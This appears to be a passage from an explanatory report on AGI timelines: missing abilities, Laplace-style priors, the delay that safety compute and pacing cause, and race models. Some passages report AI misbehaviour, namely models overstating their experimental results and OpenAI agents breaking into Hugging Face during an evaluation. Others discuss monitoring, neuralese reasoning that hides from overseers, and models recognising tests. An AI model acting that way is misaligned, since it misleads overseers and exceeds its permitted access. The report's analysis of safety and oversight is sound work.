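The schedules so far assume that present methods, with more computing power and steady improvement, lead to a general agent. If they don't, somebody must first discover a method that does, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Sceptics point to abilities that professionals have and current models mostly lack, such as learning on the job, carrying a project through for months, and doing good work even when nobody can check it quickly. If larger versions of today's training can't produce these abilities, more chips will only make models better at what they already do well.

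Many researchers recently thought that an essential idea was still missing. The AI Now Institute (2025) reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) said "scaling up current approaches to yield AGI" was unlikely or very unlikely to succeed.

That wording is narrow. Scaling up means building the same thing bigger, so a researcher who expects today's methods to succeed after a few years of ordinary improvements could also answer "unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question even more narrowly, as one about large language models. The survey had 475 respondents, but they chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may come from a smaller group. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, according to AAAI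 (2025). The answers are also old, since the panel behind the survey worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour.

### Learning on the job

An accountant who joins a firm gets better at the work over several months without a training course, but a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once its training ends. An agent can remember a client's address by keeping notes and rereading them. Notes help much less with skills that come from practice, such as negotiating.

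Training is also an inefficient way to learn. Cotra noted in the biological-anchors report that many models already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Scaling up gives a model more skills, but the sceptics argue that it doesn't make the model much faster at learning new ones, so each unfamiliar job would need another round of training.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests why more of the same data might not help. Some brain functions, such as lifelong learning and metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking), shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A doctor's written diagnosis, for example, seldom records how sure the doctor was or which alternative the doctor nearly chose. Mineault and colleagues argue that current benchmarks largely fail to measure these functions, and that the large neuroscience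 datasets that could help train AI systems to perform them don't yet exist.

Unlike an accountancy firm, an AI company can work around the problem by training its next model on what thousands of agents did at work, which benefits every copy. This could be enough for knowledge that a whole profession shares, but it would help less with the habits of a single firm, which may also refuse to hand over its records.

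The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel listed continuous learning, long-term planning and memory for past events among the shortcomings of current systems. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, agree that gaps remain but expect that ordinary research and engineering can close most of them. Khoja helped write the definition of AGI on which GPT-5 scores 57%. The disagreement is partly about whether a working form of continuous learning would count as a new idea or as another improvement to existing ones.

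### Data for months-long projects

The internet is full of finished work, such as published papers and released programs, but it has few complete records of the months spent producing that work, including the plans people dropped and the results that changed their minds. A model trained on finished papers can learn what a good experiment looks like without learning how to choose the next experiment after one fails.

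The design of transformers makes such records more important. To produce the next piece of text, a transformer repeatedly assigns weights to the earlier pieces, and each time the weights add up to 1. Going from a thousand pieces of input to a million therefore cuts the average weight a thousandfold. The model can still concentrate on a few important pieces, but it has to learn which ones matter. Engineers can also have it search a database or summarise older material, but then it has to learn what to look up and what to keep. Long projects are the natural place to learn that.

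Spending more money would speed up collecting the records, but only to a point. Suppose a company needs 100,000 recordings of six-month projects. If it pays 20,000 people to record their work, it gets 40,000 recordings a year and needs two and a half years. With 100,000 people it would need six months, and a bigger budget wouldn't shorten that because each project takes six months. Buying records that firms already hold would be faster, if the records are complete enough to be useful.

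Models might instead produce their own training data, as *Will scaling work*, an essay from before the current generation of agents, describes. Once a model succeeds at a task one time in a hundred, developers can reward the successful attempt, and the success rate might rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety. They can then move on to a longer task, at which the improved model sometimes succeeds. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that data a model generates by acting in simulations and the real world may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly, but they consider it equally possible that progress with present methods will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

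Time horizons kept growing quickly through 2026, so a shortage of long records hasn't yet stopped progress. But METR's tasks have results that somebody can check. The method in the essay depends on this, because developers can't reward the one good attempt in a hundred unless they can identify it. Tests may show within minutes whether a program works, but a new pricing strategy may take a year to show results, however fast the agent is.

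### Work that nobody can check quickly

The gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks may be widening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they want to test repeatedly whether the gap closes.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering either question. The original authors graded the results and rejected the agents' papers.

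Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach to it. Still, the result fits METR's finding that agents designed no useful evaluations and Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method. Narayanan accepts that the agents' limits in creativity and judgment could disappear in the near future. He puts more weight on another obstacle. People can hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify as tasks, but somebody must still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. If that remains true, a law firm would still need its lawyer even if an agent could finish every task on the lawyer's list.

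### What the results of 2026 answer

Sceptics have a poor record on specific claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that AI had quickly disproved many prominent claims about what only people could do, and Genewein and colleagues list more recent achievements that would have surprised most of the people AAAI surveyed.

In mathematics, AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that a computer can check. Nobody had written these proofs before, so they show that models can do more than repeat or rearrange their training data, and that a model can keep a long argument consistent. But a proof is either valid or not, so these results are only weak evidence of how well models do work without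 a clear test.

The software results are more directly relevant to long projects. AI agents translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that would let an ordinary user take control of a computer. So agents can now complete at least some jobs that would take a person months. But both jobs had an unusually clear goal, and few clients describe what they want that precisely. The translated program had to behave like the original, and a security flaw either gives an attacker control or doesn't.

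In science, groups of agents have proposed new uses for existing drugs by generating hypotheses and ranking them against each other. Choosing which hypothesis is worth testing in a laboratory requires some of the judgment that sceptics say is missing, so this is the best evidence of the three against the supposed gap. But nobody can know whether a drug helps patients until it has been tested in them, and the ranking comes long before that.

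None of these achievements required an agent to spend months in one job and get better at it, so the doubt that agents can do this is as strong as it was in 2025. The claims that models can't do original work or handle large projects have become much weaker since then.

We can't tell from past progress whether the remaining work will require a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes, which supports Khoja and Hiscott's view. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to the switch to transformers. If one idea accounted for that much of the gain, further progress might depend on finding another.

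### Forecasting something nobody has thought of

A forecaster can't extend a trend towards an unknown idea, because there is nothing to measure. One alternative is to ask how long people have tried and failed to find it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this approach to ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that we have no idea what that chance is. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(*n* + 2), as if we had also seen one success and one failure before we began. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing a general agent. The chance of failing again next year is 71/72, and the chance of failing ten years in a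 row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

which leaves a 12% chance of success within ten years. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

We can apply the same formula to researchers' work instead of years. If people have put a million person-years into AI since 1956 and will put in another million over the next decade, the formula gives 1,000,000/2,000,001, or about 50%.

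Changing the length of the time unit makes almost no difference. With 840 months of failure and 120 months to come, the chance is 12.5%. The chance depends on the ratio of future trials to past ones. The next decade adds one-seventh to the years spent so far, but in this example it doubles the total effort, because the field has grown so much. If total effort grows by a factor of *k*, the chance is about 1 − 1/*k*, so tripling it would give 67%.

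Whether to measure the search for a missing idea in years or in researchers' work depends on how discoveries happen. Counting years makes sense if the idea depends on something that more researchers can't speed up, such as progress in another science. Counting researchers' work makes sense if each person-year adds another chance of finding the idea. But this overestimates the value of extra work if researchers duplicate each other's efforts or have already tried the easy ideas. It is also unclear how to count AI agents. If they do the engineering but can't make progress on open questions, adding millions of them improves the chance of discovery much less than their hours of work suggest.

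### Davidson's correction

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) found that the plain rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 when trials were counted in years and 71% when they were counted in researcher-years. He rejected both figures. The rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The length of the unit does matter here, because counting in months raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Epoch AI, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, expects the plain rule to do especially badly when success probably takes a long time and people have been trying for only a short time.

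Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance for the first trial using knowledge of similar projects. One of the comparisons was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Considering several such comparisons, he settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the first trial has a chance of 1/*N*, the formula becomes

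chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

and setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *N* at 300, the chance for the ten years after 2026 falls from 12% to 2.6%. Even with *N* at 100 it is only 5.6%.

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 depended on the unit he counted. It was 4% counting years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting the computing power used for the largest models. When counting research effort, he treated each 1% increase in the total as one trial, rather than each researcher-year, to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

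The method deliberately ignores how good AI has become. Davidson compares it to the view of somebody isolated since 1956 who received only annual reports on the resources going into AI and on whether anybody had built AGI yet. His percentages are a starting point for adding other evidence, so they don't contradict the much earlier dates from time horizons. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning and that the method is therefore useless.

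Applying Laplace's rule to one missing idea also requires deciding when the search for it began. If researchers have seriously looked for a way to make large models learn on the job only since about 2020, they have failed for six years instead of 70. The rule then gives a 59% chance of success in the next ten. This figure is optimistic for the same reasons as any other from the plain rule, but 70 years of failure to build a general agent may be weak evidence about a problem that researchers could hardly have studied until recently.

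The chance of discovering a missing idea affects the forecast more when an idea is more likely to be missing. Suppose present methods, if they are sufficient, will produce a general agent within ten years. For someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that they are sufficient, the overall chance of a general agent in that time is 74% if the missing idea has a 12% chance of being discovered within the ten years, and 85% if it has a 50% chance. For someone who gives present methods only a 25% chance of being sufficient, the figures are 34% and 63%. The calculation also assumes that a general agent follows soon after the discovery.

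### From discovery to a general agent

Steven Byrnes thinks a method that learns the way the brain does might go from unimpressive to general with little further research. If so, the date of the discovery would determine most of the schedule, and a large staff or budget would save little time afterwards. Forecasters who extend trends in today's models would also get little warning, because the new method would hardly affect those trends until it was nearly finished.

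Byrnes's early post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* sets out part of the reasoning. It assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people can understand this algorithm but haven't yet discovered it. Byrnes uses these assumptions to ask what would happen next. He says he doesn't exactly believe them, and he offers no evidence for them.

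Training might be cheap. Cotra estimated that a brain performs 10^24 operations during a human upbringing. That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and it is about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Cotra expected a computer to need roughly a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Byrnes expects it to need less than a brain, because a programmer who understands what a circuit does can skip simulating its neurons. For example, a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm could become one line of code for a sine wave. If Cotra is right, training would take about twice Grok 4's computation, which only a few companies could afford.

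Training might also be quick. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II took about 10^23 operations over 14 days, so ten times as many operations would take 140 days on the same hardware. Byrnes expects that, after many smaller studies, one or two full training runs could be enough.

The slower part would be turning a rough program into dependable tools. Neural networks took about seven years to go from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed that a brain-like method would take three to six years, because the chips, money and trained engineers already exist. He thought it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that the whole process would take less than ten years. This is much longer than "little further research" suggests, although AI agents that are good at engineering could now shorten it.

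Cotra gave little weight to the idea that a transformative AI could be trained with only as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, partly because companies could already afford that much and had not built one. Byrnes answers that nobody can run an algorithm before discovering it. That is a fair reply, but it means the failure to build such a system can hardly count against the theory.

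The history of language models is a better reason for doubt. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and its successors needed seven years of larger training runs and better methods to reach a horizon of a working week. A brain-like method would have to skip most of that refinement. It might if it learned as efficiently as a person, but people also learn by acting in the world and waiting to see what happens. If the method needed years of such experience in sequence, faster chips wouldn't help. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely and expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide most of what it needs.

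Even if Byrnes is right about the research, money could still matter if the new method, like the transformer, shows its full advantage only at large scale.

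## How much delay does safety work cause?

The computing power Anthropic uses for safety research probably delays the company by only a week or two. Long waits before using a new model, or a strict limit on capability research, could delay a general agent by months, perhaps a year.

Capability research makes models more capable, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, for example by finding out whether a model deceives its users. Safety work slows a project when it takes chips and people away from capability research, when the team has to wait for tests, and when it rules out an efficient design. It can also save time, because a reliable model is more useful.

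### What a share of the chips costs

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't measure the whole effort.

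Gan's model can be used to estimate the delay from giving a share of compute to safety research. In the model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. In the reference case, capability research gets 50% of the chips, safety research 5% and customers 45% during the 18 months from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

Halving the share for capability research cuts the pace, with the same model and the same stock of chips, to √½, or 71%, yet the finish moves only from month 18 to month 22.1. The stock of chips doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the research capacity that the developer accumulates in *T* months is proportional to

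2^(*T*/12) − 1

After 18 months the expression equals 1.83. With half the share, each month adds only 71% as much, so the developer must continue until the expression reaches 1.83/0.71, or 2.59, which takes 22.1 months.

The table applies the same formula to a developer that starts with Anthropic's 6% and would finish in 18 months.

| Safety share of research compute | Time to finish | Compared with 6% |
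|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 months | Ten days sooner |
| 6% | 18 months | – |
| 20% | 18.9 months | Four weeks later |
| One third | 20 months | Two months later |
| One half | 21.7 months | Nearly four months later |

Even if the pace rose in proportion to compute, the 6% would cause a delay of only two weeks, because the developer gives up a fixed share of a growing stock of compute. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled reduces the growth itself, so its effect keeps accumulating.

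Safety research also needs people. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, moving a tenth of the research staff to safety would slow progress by about 6%, if the staff who moved were as good as those who stayed and AI agents didn't take over their work.

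### Pledges and delivery

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible ten months later, in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised share.

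The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as its research compute did up to 2025, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 0.6% of the total three years later.

Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although budgets also include salaries, and safety research probably has a larger share of the staff than of the chips. According to the table, giving safety a third of research compute would cause a delay of about two months. That is a serious delay for a company with a rival close behind, but it is shorter than the uncertainty in any forecast of when a general agent will arrive.

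### Waiting for tests

Testing a model before public release delays customers more than researchers, who can often use it inside the company in the meantime. Competition can shorten the tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones.

A waiting period slows research directly if it covers a developer's internal use of a new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Forecasters call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic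 would try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's simulation to estimate how much a wait would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day case generously assumes that the wait applies to every small model improvement.

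In both cases, the delay to the first milestone is roughly as long as the wait, and the second is delayed by up to twice as long. The delays accumulate because researchers use each model to help build the next. Having to use an older model slows their work on its successor, and then they have to wait for the successor too.

Postponing a training run causes much less delay. Lifland's simulation suggests that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while all other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers keep finding better algorithms in the meantime, and the postponed run can use them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a burst of progress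 once training resumes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also favors limits on research compute over six-month pauses in training.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests having companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research.

Monitoring AI agents while they work seems to cause few interruptions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. These figures don't include the time staff spend building the monitors or the chips needed to run them.

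### Designs that developers avoid

Today's reasoning models write out their reasoning in words, so people can check it for signs of deception. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", from one step of its reasoning to the next. These lists can carry more information than words, so the model might reason more efficiently, but people couldn't read them.

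Avoiding neuralese could therefore cause a delay, but there is no good measurement of how long. If neuralese made training twice as efficient, avoiding it would cause a delay of three months, given that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The delay would be longer if neuralese, like the transformer, helped more at larger scale, and there would be no delay if it worked no better than words.

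### When safety work saves time

The best-known case of safety research that made models more useful is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

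Reliability may matter even more now that agents do research. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the first two overstated their results. A researcher who can't trust an agent's report has to check the work or repeat the experiment, so training agents to report honestly would reduce a risk and speed up the project.

Such gains could offset part of the delays in the table, and for some safety work they could outweigh the delay. They are much less likely for work such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which mainly helps the developer decide whether to hold the model back.

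### Who should give up the chips?

Extra chips for safety work must come from those used for capability research or those used to serve customers. If they come from those serving customers, capability research keeps its share and no milestone is delayed. Gan asks which choice would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) for the same loss of service to customers.

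In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. If *s* is the share of compute for safety, the rate of learning relative to the reference case is

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Half of the learning continues without dedicated chips, for example from studying models already in use. Dedicating more chips speeds up the other half, but with diminishing returns, so raising the share of dedicated chips from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning overall by only about 36%.

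The table shows what happens when customers give up 11.5% of the value of their AI services over the 18 months, which equals about two months of average service.

| Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at the start, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

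None of these plans delays any milestone. Spending on safety early works better because the knowledge gained reduces the risk at every later stage. Customers also lose less early on, when there are fewer chips and models are weaker.

The inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the value of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If safety research achieves less than that, the benefit would be smaller. With a starting risk of 25%, the best plan in the table lowers the risk to 14%. From either starting point, the plan roughly halves the total hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole period, so the proportional benefit hardly depends on the starting risk.

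Whether capability research should also give up compute for safety work depends on what happens to its chips once the developer reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If customers can use them all immediately, they lose a lot with each month of delay, and would lose less if the chips for safety work came from their share from the beginning. If customers can't use them, they lose little from delay, and the best plan with a constant split cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 41%, which delays the finish by about five weeks and lowers the risk to 55%.

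The answer also changes when capability research already has a very large share of compute, above 64% in Gan's model, because taking a little from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. This suggests that chips should come from capability research first, though research's true share could still be below 64%.

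### A 15% cap

The AI Futures Project proposes taking far more compute from capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting this research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their hypothetical example of a milder limit, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

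We can check the one-year estimate with Gan's formula. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces the pace to 48%, and 18 months become just over 27, a delay of nine months. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute also gives a delay of about nine months.

The AI Futures Project thinks compute matters more than that. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the group's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With that estimate, the same formula gives a delay of nearly eleven months. A year is therefore plausible, but this is not independent support, because the 18-month starting point comes from the same group. Tadepalli gives a separate reason to expect a large effect. He argues that Anthropic has increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, so AI accounts for less than half of the company's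 recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

A company could quickly reverse the delay, because the chips would still exist. If it lifted the cap and returned to 66%, its research compute would rise 4.4-fold and its pace would roughly double at once. Forethought makes a similar objection to a longer plan by the AI Futures Project, in which countries would agree to pause software progress while the stock of chips grew a hundredfold in three years. If the agreement collapsed, the intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks.

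### Checking where the chips go

A cap works only if outsiders can check it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips are easier to check than ideas, because they are countable and only a few companies own large numbers of them. According to the brief, outsiders should be able to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future.

In Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company first records every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. It converts the use of different kinds of chip into a common unit. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an independent auditor checks them. The company also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability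 research, so that readers can judge whether it labeled them honestly.

A company could cheat by running research on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland gives a subtler example, in which a model officially serving customers does AI research and the company brings the results in-house. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. By Gan's formula, its delay would then be seven months instead of nine.

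### Telling safety research from capability research

Identifying which computing jobs are safety work is harder than counting the chips they use. An auditor can often see whether a chip is training a model or serving customers, but training a model to stop cheating on programming tests looks much like training it to program better. One job may also do both, since a model that can't pass by cheating has to learn to solve the problem.

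Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety work. But it also puts some of the most useful safety work under the cap, where it competes for chips with work that only makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, would have been capped. A looser rule would protect such work but would give companies a reason to describe ordinary improvements as safety research.

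The overlap also makes it harder to decide in advance how much compute safety should get. Gan compares a fixed division of compute with the best one a regulator could choose after learning how safety research works. The fixed division raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the 11.5% budget when safety research doesn't advance capability. The increase can reach 5.9 points when it does, if customers can use all the chips that capability research frees at the end. In that case, safety research causes less delay than the regulator allowed for, so the developer could have done more of it.

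## What is extra time worth, and who can afford to take it?

Extra time makes a general agent safer only if safety researchers use it to learn something that still applies to later, stronger systems. In one calculation, an early one-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the chips it frees go to safety research. A developer can take such a pause without falling behind if its rivals would need at least a year to catch up, or if they slow down too.

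### What researchers do with the time

Some safety work has to happen in sequence. To find out whether a training method stops a model from deceiving its users, researchers train a model, look for cases where it still deceives people, change the method and train again. They then have to repeat the tests on a more capable model, because a method that worked on the weaker model may fail on it.

Adding chips therefore speeds up safety research by much less than the increase in chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that if a company moved all of its chips to safety research, 20 times the usual share, researchers would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Even at that speed, they would need 2.9 months to halve the danger from later models.

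Other safety work needs a capable model to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks or months after developers have an AGI to test. He expects about another year of fast progress after that, then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

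AI agents could do some of this safety research, but Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". Agents do best at work where success can be tested quickly, which is often impossible in safety research. For example, a model may behave well in a test because it is safe, or because it recognised that it was being tested. Agents also speed up capability research, so they help safety research catch up only if they speed up safety research more.

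### Early and late pauses

A month of delay isn't worth the same at every stage. Gan again uses the 18-month scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, a short pause reduces *H* each month by about

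*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is roughly the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start, a one-month pause reduces total hazard by 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.12. The reduction shrinks as development continues, because less hazard remains and the current model is more dangerous. After month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good.

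A later pause could be better because stronger models might make safety research more productive, and because lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which the chips for capability research are used for safety research instead.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
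|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then by just three percentage points. Starting too late is a much bigger mistake, because three-quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months.

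If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. Stretching the 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. An early pause still lowers it by nearly five points, because chips accumulate during the pause and the company later moves through the dangerous stages faster. This result depends on Gan's assumption that faster progress doesn't make each new step more dangerous.

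Bostrom recommends almost the opposite timing, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would often have developers reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. They disagree mainly because Bostrom's calculations assume the AI can cause a catastrophe only after people launch it, which makes studying it first fairly safe, while Gan's assume a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, which favours Gan's assumption.

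### Why a small lead buys little safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the race to build AI as a simple game. Each team has a level of skill and chooses once how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of care.

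Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a safe win by the rival 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The leader has a lead in skill of Δ and chooses care *s*, and both teams know each other's skill. To win, the rival must take slightly less care than *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). The rival therefore holds back only if

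*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a care level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 90%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 60%, because the rival minds less about losing.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, the companies put a larger share into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of companies, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number.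 Mergers or limits on resources can therefore help in some markets.

### When companies can respond to each other

Companies choose only once in both of these games, but real companies can watch their rivals and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety measures can handle, and a disaster ends both companies' profits.

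Each company's profit is proportional to e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. A company's capability grows faster by 1 − *g* if it races than if it keeps pace with safety. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this value, both gain by racing, and lasting restraint is impossible. When the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, a company can do better by holding back even if its rival always races. Between the two values, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

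In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If both then advance no faster than safety does, the leader has exchanged its lead for lasting protection. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's expected profit is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising company race when it doesn't trust its rival.

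Companies close to a rival therefore act more recklessly when they choose only once, but evenly matched companies that can respond to each other have a chance to slow down together. If safety is too far behind, though, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

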